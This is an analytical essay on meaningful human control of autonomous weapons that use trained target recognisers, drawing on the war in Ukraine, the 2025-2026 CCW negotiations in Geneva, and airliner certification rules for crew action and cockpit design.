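# Meaningful Human Control of Learned Autonomous Targeting, Compared with Safety Certification in Aviation and Nuclear Power

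## Learned targeting and safety certification: the background

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. Armies have owned such weapons for decades. Older ones recognise targets using rules written by engineers, but a growing number of designs use a machine-learning model trained on pictures. Diplomats, armed forces and campaigners say that people must keep control of these weapons, a requirement called meaningful human control, but they disagree about what counts as such control.

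Civil aviation and nuclear power have faced a similar problem for much longer. Pilots and reactor operators help keep an aircraft or a reactor safe, so before a design enters service, a regulator has to decide when it may rely on them and what evidence would justify doing so. The regulator also wants proof that the machine meets its written requirements. Whether any of this carries over to a weapon that uses a trained model depends on how attacks, trained models and safety cases work.

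### The steps of an attack

An attack on a particular object has four steps. The first, finding it, means only noticing that something is there. Identifying it means determining what it is, such as whether the shape under the trees is a tank or a tractor. Selecting it means deciding to attack that object at that moment with a particular weapon. Engaging it means releasing the weapon and guiding it to impact.

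Selecting a target requires more than identifying it correctly. The law of armed conflict also requires the attacker to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions, as the Turkish news channel Anews explains in its report on the diplomatic talks about these weapons. A machine can take over any of the four steps, and existing arrangements differ in which steps it has taken over.

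| Arrangement | Find | Identify | Select | Engage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely flown drone | Person, through a camera | Person | Person | Person |
| Software that recommends targets | Machine | Machine proposes | Person | Person, with a separate weapon |
| Terminal guidance | Person | Person | Person | Machine |
| Autonomous weapon | Machine, where a person sent or placed it | Machine | Machine | Machine |

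None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine uses a pressure plate to find, identify, select and engage its target. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the US Defense Department's definition, which is based on selecting and engaging targets without further operator intervention, covers landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home on radars. A landmine identifies and selects its target in a single step, because it attacks whatever sets off its trigger. The same is true of most weapons that attack on a recogniser's output, however good the recogniser is.

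### Specified and learned behaviour

A missile that homes on radars is a good example of a system that follows a specified rule. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, cite the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy. A much simplified rule might be to steer towards the source if the receiver picks up pulses between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz above a set strength, and otherwise to fly straight on. An engineer can read that rule, list the cases in which the missile will turn, and test it just inside and just outside each limit. The rule may still be a bad one, because many civilian ships carry navigation radars that transmit in this band, and the missile would home on them without any malfunction.

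Nobody can write a rule that defines "armoured vehicle" in terms of pixels, because the same tank looks different from above, in snow, under a net or half behind a barn. Developers therefore train a model, called a target recogniser, to decide from sensor data whether an object belongs to a permitted class of target. To train it, they collect pictures and label each one. For self-targeting drones, this typically means thousands of images for broad categories such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

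The model itself is a long calculation. Pixel values go in, the calculation combines them with a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, and out comes a score between 0 and 1 for each class. The weights usually start out random, and the scores are then worthless. Training corrects them a few pictures at a time. Suppose a labelled photograph of a tank gets a score of 0.2 for "armoured vehicle". A standard penalty is −ln p, where p is the score for the right label, so this answer costs 1.61, while a score of 0.9 would have cost 0.11. The training program works out for every weight *w* whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and moves the weight a small step (of size η) in the direction that lowers it:

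new *w* = old *w* − η × (rate of change of the penalty with *w*)

After many passes over the pictures, the average penalty is low and the developers stop training. The weights are now fixed, and they determine how the recogniser responds to any picture, including pictures unlike anything in the training set. They contain no explicit definition of a tank. Training uses whatever features lower the penalty, and if the tanks in the pictures mostly stood in mud and the tractors on tarmac, mud is one of those features. Someone then writes one explicit rule, a threshold, so that the weapon treats an object as a target if its score exceeds, say, 0.8. Raising the threshold makes the weapon miss more tanks, and lowering it makes the weapon treat more tractors as targets.

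The training data therefore serve much of the purpose that a specification serves elsewhere, but little information about them is public. The South Korean maker of the Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises a model trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculated that these would fill between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that this is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles with people in them. Running time is a rough measure, since carefully chosen stills vary far more than neighbouring frames of a film, and the paper allows that the developers probably chose theirs with care. But a buyer cannot tell from the number of frames which vehicles, seasons or disguises the pictures cover.

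According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Ukrainian developers have chosen small models and small datasets, which let them use cheap chips and retrain quickly as the enemy changes its camouflage. Each retraining produces new weights and so, strictly speaking, a new recogniser whose behaviour nobody has yet examined.

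### Learned targeting in use, 2025 and 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, and it goes out of date quickly. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June report for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop and deploy drones with machine-learning capabilities. By the end of 2026, there were reports of all three automated arrangements in the table, though their quality varied widely.

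Software that recommends targets leaves the selection to a person. Israel's Lavender gives each person in a database a risk score based on call and message records, social media connections and changes of address, according to Wood and colleagues, who draw on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that analysts using such systems went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. In the 2026 war on Iran, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. At a hundred proposals a day, how much selecting a person still does depends on how many people share the work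 and what information they can see.

Terminal guidance is the most widely used learned function in the weapons themselves. A person chooses the target and the machine flies the last stretch. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the news site's summary of a New York Times investigation, describes this as the only use of machine vision at scale in the war up to August 2026. Its advantage is that jamming no longer protects the target. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* recounts a strike by a Ukrainian quadcopter, the Bumblebee, near the border village of Borysivka. The crew matched the camera picture of a warehouse against a digital map, the pilot locked on and flipped a switch, and the drone dived on its own. It lost its link near the ground but still hit the outer wall. In *Lethal algorithms*, the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe writes that a Ukrainian drone finished an attack on a Russian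 tank in the same way in November 2025, after its communications failed.

CSIS estimates that this guidance makes three to four times as many strikes succeed, raising the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent of attempts to 70 to 80 per cent. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly two million drones in total. McAuliffe finds no reliable count since then, only reports that AI-enhanced drones remain a small percentage of the total. Some of this guidance may not involve learning, since a simple tracker can follow the patch of the image that the pilot marked.

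Autonomous attacks that use a learned recogniser are rarer and harder to confirm. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer that could run recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to steer the drone.

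The best-documented case is a strike on 6 July 2026 in the city of Zaporizhzhia, where a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the station and that its software was meant to choose the exact target there, probably propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a neighbouring building and exploded before reaching the tanks. The deaths are therefore poor evidence of how well the software recognises targets, since it may have picked out what its developers intended.

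The evidence that the drones were autonomous comes from their wreckage. They had cameras and no antennas, and the group of about six emitted no radio signals. A missing antenna does not prove autonomy, because a drone can also fly a fixed route, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Ukrainian experts found stronger evidence on the unencrypted onboard computer, in code that showed which kinds of object the model could recognise and attack. Those experts belong to one side of the war, although New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode. A day after the newspaper published, the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their call for rules on autonomous weapons but had not confirmed any use in battle, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International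 Rules* (2026).

Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine has been testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that in mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their data links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this, and that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator log or video to confirm or refute the claim.

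Writers also describe these weapons differently. McAuliffe calls the Zaporizhzhia drone partly autonomous because people chose the area. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a survey of expert opinion by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, one analyst says it is too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons. The same analyst then describes an operator who guides a drone to an area where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. Both descriptions fit the definition of an autonomous weapon given above, provided the drone then attacks what it has identified.

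### The running example

Most of the arguments about control are easier to judge against a concrete example, such as an imaginary loitering munition. This is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it. An operator marks out a 5 km by 5 km square on the map, sets a limit of 30 minutes, and permits one class of target, armoured vehicles. After launch, a trained target recogniser scores objects in the camera feed, and the munition attacks when an object's score passes the threshold. A supervisor watches by video link and can abort an attack but does not start each one.

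The aircraft has to cover about 0.8 square kilometres a minute to look at the whole square once. Tractors, fuel lorries and a school bus may be somewhere in it. Attacking any of those would be a false engagement, meaning an attack on an object or person that was not a permitted target. Even if the system correctly recognises a tank, attacking it beside an occupied block of flats might be unlawful. Assuming a working video link is generous, since the drones at Zaporizhzhia had none.

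### The vocabulary of safety

Safety engineers use several ordinary words in narrow senses. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a pan of hot oil on a stove, whether or not it ever burns anyone. A failure is the loss of an intended function, as when an oven's thermostat sticks and the heating never cuts out. Severity is how bad the outcome would be, regardless of how likely it is. A fall from a roof is more severe than a fall from a kerb, even if both are equally probable. Regulators ask for more evidence as severity rises, and aviation grades its software requirements accordingly.

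Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system responding correctly when needed. A switch that turns off a kettle when it boils dry provides functional safety, but the kettle's insulated handle does not, because it protects the hand without having to respond to anything. A safe state is a harmless condition that a system can enter when something is wrong. A microwave oven enters a safe state by shutting off when somebody opens the door, and it can remain off without hurting anyone.

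Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system are right for the real task. A suit that matches every measurement on the order but is too tight to sit down in would pass verification and fail validation, as would the missile that homes on ships' radars. Certification is a formal finding by an authority, before use, that a design meets stated safety requirements. A child's car seat in Europe, for example, carries a mark showing that an authority approved the design, after crash tests, before the seat went on sale.

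Most of these terms apply easily to the munition. The hazard is an armed aircraft over populated ground, and the severity is death. The abort command is a functional safety measure because it protects people only if the link, the screen and the supervisor all respond in time. The term "failure" fits badly, because nothing has broken when the recogniser scores a tractor as a tank. The weights are as training left them, and the arithmetic is correct.

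Two questions follow. The first is whether anyone can verify, before the munition flies, that a supervisor with a video picture and an abort button would notice a wrong target and stop the attack in time. The second is whether anyone can verify what the recogniser will do over those 25 square kilometres, given that its behaviour came from training and no engineer wrote a rule to check it against. The answers bear on each other because a mediocre recogniser would be easier to accept if the supervisor dependably caught errors, and less would depend on the supervisor if the recogniser had a known and very low rate of false engagements.

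## What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. In April 2013, in its paper on British policy, *Killer Robots*, the group urged the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published that November, explained what this would involve. The people responsible for an attack need information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, and the weapon's likely effects there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

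Whether the hypothetical loitering munition passes depends on when its attack begins. If the attack begins at launch, the operator's launch command is the positive action. If it begins with the dive, nobody takes a positive action, because the supervisor can only stop a dive. Even if the attack begins at launch, the operator still lacks information about the specific target, because none has been identified yet. Much of the later disagreement is about when an attack begins.

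### Definitions centred on the operator

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed three components in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015):

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
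- Design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

Horowitz and Scharre's definition does not require anyone to be able to intervene after launch, because they wanted ordinary weapons to meet it, and nobody can recall a bullet. The munition could therefore meet the definition with its video link switched off, provided the operator knew enough beforehand, including what vehicles normally drive through the square at that hour and how often the recogniser mistakes a tractor for a tank. An operator with a week-old map and a brochure that calls the recogniser "highly accurate" has certainly made a conscious decision. Whether it was an informed one is open to argument, because the definition does not specify how much the operator must know.

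In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from the position that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts it, with no awareness of what is going on, is not exercising control. They listed four elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. A human should exercise judgement and act in time, and timely intervention should be possible. Finally, there should be accountability to a certain standard.

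On this account, the munition needs an abort command that works in time. If jamming cuts the link ten minutes into the flight, the weapon no longer meets the definition, even though the weapon itself has not changed. Transparency is difficult even with a perfect link. The screen can show that an object scored 0.86, but not that mud around the wheels accounts for most of the score.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini doubted that one amount of control could suit every weapon. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) they drew on a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most human control to least:

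1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto.
5. A program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement.

In their model, the required level of human control depends on the weapon and the setting, but people always keep three roles. They act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, make it possible to assign criminal responsibility, and ensure that moral agents make the decisions that affect life and property. The stricter levels apply by default because nobody can be sure how these weapons will behave, but states can agree on listed exceptions. A gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship might qualify for one.

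The munition is at level 4 while its link works and at level 5 when the link fails. It searches for targets where civilians live and does not qualify for a defensive exception, so under the default rule it would need approval before each dive and would no longer be an autonomous weapon. The model would give clearer results than its predecessors if states agreed on the list of exceptions, but they have not.

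### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines control without referring to an operator's button. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

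- **Tracking:** the system responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the person and the effect.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

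The tracking condition can be tested by comparing two scenes, one with a tank in an open field and the other with a tank beside an occupied block of flats. A decent commander might attack in the field but hold off beside the flats. The recogniser gives the tank a score of 0.9 in both scenes, and the munition dives in both, so the munition by itself does not track the commander's reason for holding off. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count people and institutions as parts of the system. If the supervisor notices lit windows and aborts, the system as a whole responds to that reason. Whether the munition meets the tracking condition therefore depends heavily on how dependable the supervisor is.

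The tracing condition is hard to meet when the knowledge needed to foresee a failure is split between people. For example, the developer may know that almost all the training pictures show summer landscapes, while only the operator knows that it snowed last night. A commander who has studied both the test results and the terrain might satisfy the condition, but someone has to arrange for a commander to do this, and retraining the system every few weeks makes those test results out of date.

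The attraction of this account is that it does not confuse control with being present. A carefully designed weapon with no live supervisor could pass, and a supervised one could fail. It also leaves a good deal for someone else to decide, starting with which moral reasons are the relevant ones. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control*, tried to bring it nearer to engineering with four properties:

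- The system has an explicit operating domain (the stated conditions under which it may work), drawn on moral as well as technical grounds, and keeps within it.
- People and machine have compatible pictures of the situation.
- A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility.

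The munition's square and its time limit already form a technical operating domain. A rule against attacks within 200 metres of an occupied building would add a moral boundary, but the munition would then have to recognise occupied buildings, which is another learned task. More immediately, the property about responsibility means it would be wrong to put the whole blame for a false engagement on a supervisor who had a few seconds and a blurred picture.

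### The Geneva draft of December 2025

Governments have discussed the same questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons works by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not contain the word "meaningful".

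Part I characterises the weapons as functionally integrated combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It adds that a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of the target. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair added this sentence because of concerns that "identify" would narrow the characterisation. Without it, a state could argue that the munition's operator had identified the targets by ticking "armoured vehicles".

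Part III prohibits using such a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. The munition's effects are comparatively easy to limit because it carries one warhead and stays inside 25 square kilometres, so the worst outcome is one explosion anywhere in that area. Anticipating its effects means knowing what the explosion is likely to hit, which depends on the recogniser.

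The draft then lists five measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control.

| Measure in the draft | The munition |
|---|---|
| A. A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Passes if an officer makes the assessment before launch |
| B. Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Has all four limits; "adequately anticipate" needs evidence about the recogniser |
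| C. The system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning | Passes, since its weights stay fixed in flight |
| D. People can deactivate it in time, and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | Passes with the abort command, or with only a timer |
| E. It operates in a defined perimeter and only against military objects | Passes as programmed; a false engagement would breach it in practice |

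Because measure D says "and/or", a munition with no radio, like the drones at Zaporizhzhia, could comply by blowing itself up harmlessly after 30 minutes, although nobody could stop an attack on a bus in the meantime. Measure C covers changes during a mission. A separate provision in part IV calls for a review when a modification significantly affects how the weapon identifies or selects targets, which would often include retraining between missions. According to Acheson, some observers told the chair in January that the text should also require new training for the people who use an updated system.

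So the munition could, on paper, satisfy almost everything in the list without anyone having measured how often its recogniser is wrong. Part IV does call for testing, with realistic simulations, but sets no pass mark. It also calls for steps against bias in datasets and against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

### What changed by September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its characterisation of the weapons differs from the December one in several ways. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the report describes components as "operating together" instead of "functionally integrated". This looser phrase could cover a network in which one sensor finds the target, another machine confirms it and a third fires, with the roles changing during the fight.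 The report also replaces "can" with "is capable of", and the target's engagement must now happen "in a way that results in loss of life".

The characterisation includes weapons meant for vehicles, although its words about loss of life may seem to exclude them. Before the adoption, the chair explained that it depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its purpose, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. An anti-tank munition can kill a crew, so it counts. The chair also distinguished a class of targets, within which the machine itself picks the objects, from a specific group that the attackers have determined, such as one particular formation. A munition sent after "armoured vehicles" therefore falls within the characterisation, but one sent after six tanks that a scout has just reported may not, even though the same recogniser would have to tell those six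 from the tractors around them.

The phrase about control changed as well, to "control and human judgment", and delegations argued over the word order for days. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the final week, records that Israel wanted the new order because "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, might suggest that people must supervise the weapon continuously. The United Kingdom argued that humans exercise only some of the controls a force relies on, and that judgment is what must remain human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

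Other passages disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, and lists the losses:

- references to design and development;
- the mention of ethical considerations;
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- the reference to international law as a whole, which shrank to humanitarian law.

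The chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is slightly broader on the last of these and refers to international law applicable in armed conflict. A paragraph against manufacturing or transferring unlawful weapons had already been removed the day before. The chair explained, in another United Nations transcript, that some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

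The December draft also lacked the words about predictability, and observers complained of this in January. By July the words were back, in a paragraph that the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called essential. They were removed again on the last day, in closed talks that lasted nearly 15 hours, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the Indian news agency IANS's account of a Washington Post investigation. The same account reports the removal of a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets before an attack. Some delegations had told the chair that the terms in the predictability paragraph were not agreed terms of humanitarian law and had no shared interpretation. Still, it was the provision that bore most directly on a trained recogniser. The cuts to design and development also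 matter, because a recogniser's behaviour is settled in development, long before any commander sees it. The chair says the report retains measures for various stages of a weapon's life, so development has not been dropped entirely.

The Red Cross had also wanted, since earlier drafts, to confine these weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. It argued that these remain military objectives, while the status of other objects can change within hours. A bus carrying soldiers in the morning is a lawful target at that time, but by the afternoon it may be back to carrying schoolchildren. The restriction was no longer in the draft by July, and the Red Cross asked for it again in the final week.

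Before the treaty's Review Conference, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Some delegations had objected to the verb "negotiate", and "develop" replaced it (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

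### Is the phrase too vague?

Critics say everyone can support meaningful human control because they need not agree on what it means. Legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) makes this point. It grants that the imprecision helped the phrase win broad support, and proposes existing humanitarian law as its minimum content. Later diplomacy gives the critics some evidence. Russia endorses human control but wants each state to choose its forms and methods. The United States uses its own formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In September, Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, saying that air defences may have only seconds to react and that constant control would contradict the notion of autonomy. If one state takes the phrase to mean a sound decision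 before launch and another takes it to mean a working abort command, they can sign the same text and accept different requirements for their weapons.

Panama replied that human control is neither new nor vague after ten years of detailed discussion, and that without it nobody could establish who is responsible for a war crime. The Red Cross takes the more specific view that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Singapore's air-defence gun can meet that requirement because its crew can fix in advance where it fires, for how long and at what. The munition would have real difficulty meeting it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target.

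Law often relies on vague standards. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty defines either term numerically. But decades of military manuals and some court judgments have interpreted those words, while almost nothing comparable exists for control over a trained recogniser. I do not expect a treaty to fix this, and it may not need to. The Red Cross noted in September that the proposed measures set no maximum area or duration, and it saw this as a reason why states could accept all of them. But Canada denied that the measures were cumulative obligations, and Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

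This vagueness is tolerable in a treaty because a court can judge after an attack whether the control was adequate. But someone who has to approve the munition beforehand needs a test with specific figures for the time in seconds, the number of false engagements and the size of the area, which the Geneva texts leave others to set.

### Five claims to test

Most of the definitions can be broken down into claims about particular people and a particular weapon. The table puts five of them in a form an engineer could work with, with the munition as the example.

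| Claim | What an engineer could measure | Can a test settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator understands the system | Show trained operators new scenes, ask which objects the munition would attack, and compare their answers with what it does | In part |
| The operator can predict its effects | Have operators estimate before launch what it will hit and how often it will err, then compare with many trial flights | In part |
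| The supervisor has time to intervene | Compare the time from the first sign of a wrong target to the last moment at which an abort works with the time supervisors need | Yes, for stated conditions |
| The supervisor can stop it | Count how many abort commands succeed, including under jamming | Yes, for stated conditions |
| Someone can be held to account | Check that records survive, that a named person authorised the launch, and what that person knew | No |

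Understanding has the widest support of the five. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding a key component of meaningful human control. The measurement in the table covers only whether operators know what the munition will do, which is a more modest aim than explaining its weights. A test can show that operators foresee the munition's choice in 90 scenes out of 100, but not that 90 is enough, because that depends on what is in the other ten scenes and how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

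Trials are a reliable guide to a weapon's effects only as far as they resemble the attack. Trial flights over summer farmland, for example, give little information about a snowy suburb. Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under the law, a person must make that judgement.

The two claims about intervention are the most like ordinary engineering requirements, because each can be tested by measuring a time or a number and can clearly fail the test. Both also assume a prior decision that control must continue after launch, which Horowitz and Scharre's definition does not require and several governments dispute.

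No test can settle the accountability claim. An engineer can show that the munition stores its video, and an investigator can establish who launched it and what the briefing contained. But a court must decide whether it is fair to punish that person for a tractor driver's death, and the answer may depend on the other four claims. If the operator could not have foreseen the mistake and the supervisor had no time to stop it, there may be nobody to convict, even with a complete record.

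## How aviation certification defines and tests the pilot's control

Airliner certification includes the kind of figures that the Geneva texts leave out. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to deal with a fault must justify its assumptions about how they will notice it, what they will do and whether they will have time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) check these assumptions before they approve a design. The agencies keep their rules for large aircraft closely aligned and mostly number them the same way. Three rules matter most for the pilot's control: 25.1309 on failures, 25.1302 on cockpit equipment and 25.1322 on alerts.

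### Severity and probability

Under 25.1309, the worse the consequences of a failure, the less likely it has to be. Engineers go through the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or worked wrongly. Such failure conditions include losing the wheel brakes and having the brakes come on by themselves during take-off. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance to manufacturers, sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives a probability limit for four of them.

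| Class | Effect on aircraft and passengers | Effect on the crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
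| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Too much work or distress to rely on them fully | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA wants no catastrophic failure condition to occur in the whole life of an aircraft type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. At the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, each condition would be expected to occur 0.09 times in those hours. The limit has to be this low because an airliner has many such conditions. Regulators originally assumed about a hundred, and aimed for no more than one catastrophe caused by aircraft systems in ten million flight hours.

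No single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if its calculated probability is very low, and manufacturers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight. These probabilities apply mainly to parts that break or wear out. For mistakes in software, regulators look at how rigorously the developers worked, under a standard called DO-178C.

### How the crew's response changes the class

The class of a failure depends partly on what the pilots would do about it. For example, a fault that made an airliner roll slowly to the left would be catastrophic if nobody reacted, because the aircraft would crash. If the manufacturer could count on the pilots to level the wings and switch off the faulty system, the result would be extra work and a smaller safety margin, and the fault might rank as major. A major fault is allowed to occur ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. The ban on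 single failures does not apply to major faults either, so one sensor may be acceptable where the manufacturer would otherwise have needed two or three.

The pilots' response here is a credited operator action, meaning a human action that the safety analysis counts on. Before a manufacturer takes credit for one, the FAA expects it to verify that:

- the aircraft really does give the indication, in every phase of flight and whatever the cause of the fault;
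- the crew will recognise it;
- one can reasonably expect them to complete the action successfully and in time.

The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or make the pilots neglect other safety tasks. The flight manual must describe it. The manufacturer must also consider what happens if the crew responds late or does nothing. The FAA adds that crew action should not replace proper system design.

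Pilots can only act on a fault they know about, so the warning is part of the safety case too. If a fault and the loss of its warning would together be catastrophic, that combination must meet the one-in-a-billion limit. The warning must also come while the aircraft can still recover and the crew can still act.

In aviation, the safety analysis may assume that pilots will take a required action if specialists judge that they would recognise the indication for it and that the workload is not excessive. The manufacturer does not have to estimate how often crews would fail to act, because the FAA considers such estimates currently unfeasible. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, use probabilities of operator error.

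Suppose the rolling fault occurs once in a million flight hours, which is ten times better than the limit for a major condition. If one crew in a hundred failed to correct it, it would cause a crash every 100 million hours, ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in a thousand could fail. The FAA's caution is understandable, since there is little data on rare emergencies and an invented figure would look more exact than it was. But an analysis that assumes the crew will take the right action in effect sets their failure rate at zero.

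### What the cockpit must let the crew do

A confusing cockpit may cause a pilot to respond wrongly. The FAA added section 25.1302 in 2013 to address this, seven years after EASA adopted the same requirements. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which explains the rule, notes that even trained, alert pilots make errors, and that analyses had identified crew performance and error as significant factors in most airliner accidents.

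The manufacturer must show that qualified pilots, trained on the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks it is for. In summary, the rule has four requirements:

- The crew gets the information it needs, clearly and precisely enough for the task, including the effects of its own actions where safety depends on knowing them.
- The controls allow every necessary task, and the crew can reach and use them as quickly as the task demands.
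- The equipment behaves predictably and unambiguously, and lets the crew intervene in a way that suits the task.
- As far as practicable, the design helps the crew manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service.

The last requirement covers cases such as a pilot selecting the wrong mode because two modes look alike on the display. It excludes poor handling skill in manual flight, malicious or reckless acts, and acts under duress.

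The requirement of predictable behaviour would be hard for the loitering munition to meet, because its supervisor cannot tell in advance which tractors will score above the weapon's threshold.

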